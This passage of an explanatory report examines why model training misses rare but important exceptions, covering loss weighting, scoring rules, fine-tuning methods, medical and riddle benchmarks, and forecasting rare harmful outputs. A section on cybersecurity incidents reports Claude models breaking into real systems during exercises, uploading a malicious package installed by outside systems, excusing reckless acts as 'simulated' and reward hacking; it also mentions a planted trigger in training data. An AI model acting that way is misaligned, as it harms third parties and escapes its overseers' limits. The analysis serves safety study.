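Weighting one code this way would also do little harm to predictions on ordinary logs, because the logs with that code would account for only about 1% of the total weight. But if the plant had 500 equally rare codes, together appearing in 5% of the logs, weighting them all 100-fold would give them 84% of the total. The developer would have to choose a few codes or accept worse predictions on ordinary logs.

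Weighting also doesn't supply new examples. Listing 100 coded logs takes about 2,000 bits, the same as the assumed size of the detector, so extra weight on those logs favours memorizing them as much as learning the detector. New logs with the same code would favour the detector, because they would lengthen only the list.

Similar corrections are common in image classification, where some classes have far more examples than others. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested what a classifier predicts for an image of a single solid colour, which contains nothing to recognise. Its predictions came to match the class frequencies in the training data. The match disappeared when the researchers removed the network's bias terms, which are constants added to its scores regardless of the input. A network may therefore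 store much of what it learns about class frequencies in these few constants, which are easy to adjust. Adjusting them can stop the network from favouring common classes, but it can't supply a feature that the network never learned.

### Training with other scoring rules

Replacing log loss altogether is harder for language than for a yes-or-no outcome. Shao and colleagues cite a proof that any rule that is both proper and local must have the form

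A log p + B

where A is a constant and B may depend on the outcome but not on the forecast. Every other proper rule also needs the probabilities of outcomes that didn't occur. The Brier score, for example, includes the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, so no computer could add up the squares for whole texts.

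Shao and colleagues avoided this by scoring one token at a time. A language model already calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the sum has only 32,000 terms. If every next-token probability is right, the probability of the whole text is right too, so scoring by token doesn't change which model is best.

Shao and colleagues tested the Brier score and the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, which divides the probability of the correct token by the length of the whole vector of probabilities. When they trained translation and summarization models from scratch, the models trained with log loss learned fastest and gave the best results, while those trained with the Brier score came last. They suggest this happened because log loss gives larger gradients early in training and because they had used settings chosen for log loss.

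With squared error, a model that is confidently wrong about an exception would correct itself very slowly at first, because the gradient is much smaller than with log loss. Suppose a model assigns "fault" a probability of 1% and a fault occurs. With log loss, the gradient on the score for "fault" has size 0.99. With squared error, its size is 2 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 0.02, which is about 50 times smaller.

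The alternatives to log loss did better in fine-tuning. After instruction training, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 17.6 on four translation tasks with log loss, 20.9 with the Brier score and 21.0 with the spherical score, measured by overlap with human translations. In a smaller translation model, switching scoring rules improved the translations but made log loss noticeably worse. The choice of rule can therefore matter a great deal for models that fall short of the ideal. But these tests measured the quality of ordinary translations and summaries, so they don't show that either rule helps with rare exceptions.

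### What happened in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have tested more directly whether a different loss can improve predictions of rare events. They often train models with the continuous ranked probability score. This rule takes every possible wind speed z, compares the forecast probability that the wind will be at or below z with what happened, and adds up the squared errors:

∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

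F(z) is the forecast probability that the wind speed is at or below z, y is the observed speed, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. To emphasise storms, forecasters can multiply the squared error by 1 + γ at every speed z above a threshold. The rule stays proper because the extra weight applies to the forecast of strong winds every day, including calm days. Adding the weight only on days with storms would make the rule improper, as counting "fault" 100 times does.

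In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel (2024) found that training with only the part of the score above a wind-speed threshold improved forecasts of extreme winds but worsened forecasts of ordinary winds. Mixing this weighted score with the unweighted one, or combining forecasts from models trained on each, reduced the problem. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (2025) tries to manage the same trade-off by tuning the weights and extends the tests to neural networks.

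In a simulation by Wessel and colleagues, the trade-off arose because the true distribution was not among the options. They combined two forecasts, one calibrated overall but not for extreme outcomes, and the other correct for high outcomes but too spread out for low ones. Log loss was lowest, at 1.52 in natural logarithms, with 72% of the weight on the first forecast. As they increased the emphasis on extremes, the best mixture moved towards the second forecast alone, which had a log loss of 1.58.

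The loss weights change which compromise a model with limited capacity makes, but they don't increase its capacity. Someone also has to choose a threshold in advance. Wessel and colleagues used 12.5 metres per second in their British wind tests, and only about 2.5% of observations exceeded it. Text has no scale on which the dangerous cases all lie at one end, so a person or another model would have to label them.

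### Fine-tuning on what remains unlearned

*TailSFT*, the method of Malladi and colleagues, trains less on responses that a model has already learned. It records the loss on every example before fine-tuning. In each batch, it then drops a chosen fraction of the examples whose loss has fallen the most since then, and trains on the rest. This is the kind of fine-tuning that did better with eight tries in the graph test described earlier.

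Malladi and colleagues applied the method to OLMo-3 7B, using one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. In 15 of 18 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, the model was more likely to solve a problem at least once in 16 tries. The largest improvement was 16.8 percentage points. With a single try, the success rate fell about as often as it rose.

The benefit became clearer after reinforcement learning. The table shows single-try accuracy on a set of short programming problems for models that started from each kind of fine-tuning.

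| Fine-tuning dataset | Before: ordinary | Before: TailSFT | After: ordinary | After: TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0% | 51.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Magicoder | 55.4% | 54.6% | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3% | 55.8% | 74.7% | 76.3% |

In all three cases, the model that was worse before reinforcement learning was better after it. *TailSFT* also did better after reinforcement learning in two mathematics comparisons, by 1.2 and 2.6 points. We would expect this if reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that a model already sometimes produces.

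Malladi and colleagues also provide a way to predict when *TailSFT* will help. Among problems that the original model could sometimes solve, they compared how much coverage ordinary fine-tuning lost with how much it gained. Losses exceeded gains in 11 of the 18 settings. In 10 of those 11, *TailSFT* improved coverage on these problems, and in the other it left coverage essentially unchanged. The method therefore seems to work mainly by preserving rare answers from pretraining, which doesn't help if pretraining never taught the model the answer.

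### Who has to know which exceptions matter

The remedies differ in what they change and in how much someone has to know beforehand.

| Remedy | What it changes | What someone must decide in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding some facts | Frequency of the remaining facts | Which collection is worth learning |
| Compact restatements | Frequency of the restated details | Which details to restate |
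| Selecting or repeating examples by their loss | Frequency of the selected examples | Nothing about individual examples |
| Weighting contexts | Gain from detecting them | Which contexts are exceptional |
| Weighted scores for extremes | Gain from better forecasts of extremes | A threshold and a weight |
| *TailSFT* | Share of the updates spent on unlearned responses | Which dataset to fine-tune on |

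None of these studies measured how hard it is for a model to learn a detector, but some of the remedies may make it easier. A compact record puts a name and a birth date a few tokens apart, which could make the link between them easier to learn. A plain sentence in the training text about what an error code means might also be easier to learn from than hundreds of logs, if the model can apply it to new logs.

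Methods that rely only on the loss can fail to separate exceptions from unpredictable cases, so someone may still need to know what the exceptions are. In the maintenance example, a model that predicts the base rate has the same high loss on all 10,000 logs that ended in a fault, although only 99 of them contain the error code and the rest were unpredictable. Repeating all the hard logs would therefore give "fault" extra weight, and the model would start to raise false alarms. This risk was lower for the mathematics problems of Gangavarapu and colleagues, because a hard problem usually still has an answer that a better model could work out.

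## Which rare but important behaviours training is likely to miss

The loss doesn't weight errors by their consequences, so a model can miss the exceptions people care about most. Whether it misses an exception should depend on how often the exception occurs in the training text, how many bits the model saves by recognising it, how much capacity a detector takes up, how far apart the examples are and how large the model is.

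### The checklist

| Factor | Predicted effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the training text | Models miss rarer exceptions more often | Strong: several teams varied frequency directly, and recall in large models also follows it |
| Bits saved at each occurrence | A larger saving makes up for rarity | Moderate: it follows from the loss, but most direct tests used small networks |
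| Cost of the detector | Models miss exceptions that are costly to recognise | Moderate in small networks; nobody has measured the cost in a language model |
| Gap between examples | Longer gaps hurt, mainly in small models | Moderate: one team tested it, on regression and an artificial language task |
| Model size | Larger models learn rarer exceptions | Strong for the direction, weak for the rate |

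The first three factors determine a detector's value per bit, and the model's size determines how high that value must be for the detector to be worth having. The gap between examples affects whether gradient descent finds such a detector.

The evidence on frequency and size also covers recent models. The curve that Smith and colleagues fitted to 16 models also held across a set of 38, including closed ones. It implies that larger models mainly gain knowledge of less-cited topics rather than improving equally on all topics. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which sources give different accounts. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters recalled every account for an average of 5.48% of questions, compared with 52.38% for the best open model with over a trillion parameters. Even the largest models often gave one account and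 left out another.

### A rare behaviour that is worth more than a common one

Suppose behaviour A is continuing a document in the notation of an obscure instrument. It occurs in 1 document in 10 million and changes the loss on 300 tokens by 5 bits each. Behaviour B is choosing an unusual word in a safety notice. It occurs in 1 document in 100,000 and changes the loss on one token by 3 bits.

| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
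|---|---|---|
| Bits saved per occurrence | 1,500 | 3 |
| Average gain per document (bits) | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| Occurrences in a billion documents | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total saving in a billion documents (bits) | 150,000 | 30,000 |

Learning A lowers the loss five times as much as learning B, even though B is a hundred times more common. A model with room for only one should learn A if both need the same capacity, but B if A needs more than five times as much capacity as B.

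The calculation assumes that A saves 5 bits on all 300 tokens. During training, a model predicts each token from the real tokens before it, so it may pick up the pattern partway through the document without having learned the notation beforehand. If it learned the pattern after ten tokens, prior knowledge of A would save only 50 bits, and A would be worth a sixth as much as B. A and B would be worth the same if A saved 5 bits on 60 tokens.

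A's examples are also much further apart. With 1,000 documents in a batch, B would appear about once every 100 batches and A about once every 10,000. Both gaps are longer than any that Huang and colleagues tested with single examples, but the model is more likely to forget A between examples, especially if it is small. Training may therefore favour B even though the loss favours A.

### Exceptions that change one word

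Nearly all valves close clockwise. Suppose one rare type closes anticlockwise, but its instructions are otherwise the same as those for other valves. Recognising that type improves a language model's prediction of only one word. If the model would otherwise give "anticlockwise" a probability of 1%, recognising the valve can reduce its loss by at most about 6.6 bits per mention.

Knowing a rare language could reduce a model's loss on a single manual by thousands of bits, because the language affects every word. The model should learn the language long before it learns which way to turn a valve, if both are equally common and equally hard to learn, even if turning the valve the wrong way would flood a building. This prediction follows from how the loss is calculated, but the injection experiments provide little direct evidence for it, because they mostly varied how often something occurred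 and not how many words it changed.

### Cues that matter only in combination

Two medicines that are safe alone can be dangerous together. A model that has learned about each separately may still miss the interaction, and learning only half of the rule does little to reduce the training loss.

Changing the maintenance example shows why. Suppose the dangerous sign is a pair of codes, each present in one log in 100, independently of the other. A fault becomes 99% likely only when both appear, which happens in one log in 10,000. A detector for the pair has the same gain as the original detector, about 0.00065 bits per log. A model that detects just one of the codes gets about 8% of that, because one code alone raises the chance of a fault only from 1% to 2%. Detecting the pair probably also takes more of the model's resources.

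*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,443 simulated medical consultations, half about contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe for a patient) and half about interactions between drugs. The models had particular trouble when a patient's description implied the risk without stating it. That fits the prediction, but an implied risk also takes more reasoning to spot, so the result doesn't show that pretraining failed to give the models a detector for such risks.

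### Conditions people rarely write down

The antibiotic ciprofloxacin can worsen muscle weakness in people with myasthenia gravis, so doctors advise them to avoid it. An article about an antibiotic will nearly always mention the infections it treats, but may leave out a warning that applies to few readers.

Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, measured this gap for 574 drugs. For each drug, they used a medical database to select three conditions that it treats and three that rule out its use, then searched for those conditions in the drug's Wikipedia article, 40 research abstracts and its official US label. Comparing conditions within each drug keeps famous drugs, which have longer articles, from distorting the result.

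| Text | Treated conditions named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| Research abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |
| Official labels (472 drugs) | 23.7% | 22.9% |

The abstracts showed a gap even though half of the search targeted adverse effects and contraindications. The percentages are low partly because the database often lists a specific form of a disease where the text names only the general disease.

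Rayeed and colleagues gave five Qwen2.5 models five-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on treated conditions rose from 31.5% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% for the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, compared with 20% for guessing. If the training text hardly mentions a fact, a larger model has little more to learn from.

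But missing text can't be the whole explanation. Even when Wikipedia named the condition, the largest model answered correctly for 84% of treated conditions and only 40% of contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest this is because articles state a drug's uses prominently but put its warnings in long lists. They didn't have the models' training text, so the link between coverage and accuracy is only a correlation. The models are also small by current standards. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health, and their scores for awareness of contraindications ranged from 18.4% to 94.3%, so the best recent models seldom fail in this way.

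### Cases under a very strong default

A strong default makes an exception more surprising, so learning to detect it reduces the loss more. But a half-learned detector also achieves a larger share of that reduction. For the error code, raising the probability of "fault" from 1% to only 30% achieved three quarters of the possible reduction. If the starting probability were 1 in 10,000, raising it to 30% would achieve 87%, and a model that always outputs its most likely answer would still miss every fault.

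Altered versions of famous puzzles test this kind of failure. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and leave on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so that the literal answer is right, and made similar changes to 29 other riddles. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. People answered 50.5% of the real riddles correctly and 80.5% of the altered ones.

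About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that expecting a trick is rational, since text that looks like a riddle nearly always has one. That fairly describes a prediction from base rates, but the models could also have used the word "Monday", which was in the text.

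The models weren't using extended reasoning, which might have helped. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompting for structured reasoning improved the results but didn't remove the gap. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), every model did better when the same easy problem appeared in an unfamiliar setting, so the models could solve the problem, but the famous wording made them more likely to fail.

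Results are similar for images. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures. One picture in each pair had the wrong number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models that accept images, average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5, one of the newest, scored 96.9% and 47.5%. People scored above 97% on both. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. They were much more likely to give the usual count when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

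*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) earlier found a larger drop, from 100% to 17%, in five models that are now old. The two studies used different pictures, so comparing them doesn't show how much models have improved.

The size of the drop depends on the subject, as these results for GPT-5 from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) show.

| Subject | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on altered images | Usual answer given to altered images |
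|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |

GPT-5 did better on altered industrial images than on the originals. This may be because a defect is a likely answer to a question about an industrial part, so the model has no strong default answer to overcome.

All these tests used finished models, which had been through several kinds of training. The results confirm that strong defaults cause errors, but they can't show how much of the problem comes from pretraining.

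Training will probably miss a rare stopping condition for the same reason. Suppose a model must stop a long task if it reaches a computer outside the exercise. In almost every example it has learned from, the right next step is to continue.

### When a real system looked like part of a simulation

Some recent incidents resemble this prediction. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which the AI company's Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The exercises asked the models to find a secret piece of text on a target computer. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

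In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence as signs of the real internet.

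Base rates could explain why a model assumes its surroundings are simulated. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations, so the assumption is usually right during training. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards it when uncertain. It also found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model correctly concluded that its surroundings were simulated and used this to excuse reckless or dishonest acts.

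The main rival explanation is that the model was already committed to the task and used its reasoning to justify continuing. Several of Anthropic's experiments support this view. When researchers replayed the moment before the model settled on its plan and added signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. If its only problem had been a wrong base rate, it should have changed course once it considered the target likely to be real. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between.

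But the model's belief about whether the situation was real did matter to some extent. When the researchers added a statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued the upload by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a target that it recognised as a real company, apparently assuming that it had permission, so mistaking reality for a simulation can't explain that case.

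Training may have contributed in other ways. For Mythos 5's final training, Anthropic left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed. A version trained with more of these tasks showed less biased reasoning in tests. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it also suspects that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training tasks are scored) made some models more willing to leave their test environments.

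These incidents illustrate how a strong default can override contrary evidence, but their cause is not established. They are weak evidence about pretraining, since reinforcement learning alone could have produced the behaviour.

In the fourth incident, the stopping condition failed in another way. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had learned when to stop, at least at first, but had no working way to do so. It accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but the abort command didn't work because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times over the session, but it also broke into someone else's machine.

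### Rare behaviours that models should learn well

The checklist also predicts which rare behaviours a model should learn. A model should learn a rare language or file format if it affects enough tokens, as behaviour A does. It should memorize a software licence that appears word for word on thousands of websites, even if licences are a tiny share of the text. It should also do well on exceptions with an unmistakable cue that its existing features can detect. The rare trigger that Souly and colleagues planted in about 250 documents had two of these advantages, because it was a distinctive string and a long run of unusual tokens followed it.

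Some rare events are written about often. Few conversations about health involve an emergency, but people write a great deal about the warning signs of heart attacks and strokes. In *WHBench*, recognition of urgent cases ranged from 88.7% to 100% across models, a far narrower spread than for contraindications. We would expect this difference from the checklist, although the benchmark didn't measure how often either kind of advice appears in training text.

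### Splitting results by frequency

An average score hides the failures the checklist predicts, so researchers should group test questions by how often each exception appears in the training text. If the model's limited capacity causes the failures, accuracy should drop for exceptions that appear less often than some threshold, and that threshold should be lower for larger models. Researchers can count the appearances directly when a model's training text is public, as it is for OLMo 2.

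Apart from frequency, the groups should differ as little as possible. Obscure drugs may have unusual names and short articles as well as rare contraindications. *LABEL* avoids much of this problem by comparing within each drug, but contraindications may still be harder than uses for reasons unrelated to frequency. For example, they may be harder to distinguish from related diseases.

Controlled injection gives stronger evidence. Researchers can invent error codes, assign their outcomes at random, and insert logs containing them into ordinary training text at chosen frequencies. Testing the model on new logs with the same codes would then show whether it had learned detectors or memorized examples.

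This could also settle the comparison between A and B. One group of codes could be rare and change many tokens, while another is common and changes only one token, with similar cues and the same total gain. If only gain and cost matter, a model should learn both groups equally well. If forgetting between examples also matters, it should learn the rare group less well, and the difference should shrink in larger models. Varying the gaps between examples while keeping the totals fixed would test this further.

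### Not learned, or learned but not used

When a model gets an exception wrong, it may have no internal detector for the exception, or it may have one that fails to change the output. Researchers can help distinguish these cases with a probe, supported by simpler tests. A probe is a small classifier trained to tell from the model's internal activity alone whether the exception is present.

| Test | Expected if not learned | Expected if learned but not used |
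|---|---|---|
| Probe for the exception on new cases | Near chance | Accurate |
| Ask about the exception on its own | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| Add a general reminder that cases may be unusual | Little change | Some improvement |

A probe's classifier may extract information that the model never uses, so a successful probe isn't conclusive. Running the same probe on an untrained network shows how much the classifier can learn without the model's training. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress the relevant internal activity and see whether the model's answer changes.

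Alzahrani and colleagues did something similar with altered images. When models counted correctly, their attention to the relevant parts of the picture was higher, by 35% in one model and 20% in another. Artificially increasing that attention raised average accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and a written warning that counts might be unrealistic raised it by 4.3. Both gains suggest that the models had some of the evidence but didn't use it. But the gains are small compared with a 42-point gap, and the 3.3-point gain uses the best of 12 settings for each model.

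The evidence on contraindications points more towards models not having learned the facts. When Rayeed and colleagues supplied a passage naming the condition, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on contraindications and 11.1 on treated conditions, so the models could use a safety fact once they had it. But a passage would also help a model that had stored the fact and couldn't retrieve it, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) identifies recall as the bottleneck for factual knowledge. To attribute either kind of failure to pretraining, researchers would also need to run the tests before any later training.

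### What a clean test can rule out

The rule that it takes about 3/q samples to find an output of probability q also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are found. If a model completes 30,000 independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

Targeted tests are much more efficient when someone knows what to look for. Among 30,000 random maintenance logs, only about three would contain the dangerous code. If testers instead collected 300 logs with the code and the model got them all right, its failure rate on such logs would be below about 1%. Since the code appears in one log in 10,000, missed codes would cause at most about one failure per million logs. The 300 targeted tests give a bound 100 times tighter than the 30,000 random ones, but only for that code.

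Jones and colleagues offer a way to estimate risks that a test is too small to reveal, without knowing the exception in advance. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the target behaviour, rather than recording only whether it produced a bad response. A query with a chance of one in 10,000 will usually look safe in a single trial, but knowing that probability helps estimate how bad the worst queries in a larger set may be.

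Let Q(n) be the probability exceeded by only one query in n. The method converts each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the log of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

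They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

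Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right 75% of the time about when the worst query's probability would exceed one half. The researchers also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions developers give a model, would lead it to choose options such as seeking power. Those questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not match what a model would do when acting freely.

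The forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test queries came from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues also warn that a small test may not capture the extreme tail. A missing exception detector could cause this problem. A random sample of 1,000 maintenance logs has about a 90% chance of containing no coded log, so the failure probabilities for all the sampled logs could be tiny. The first coded log might then have a failure probability of 99%, far above what a line through the earlier scores would predict.
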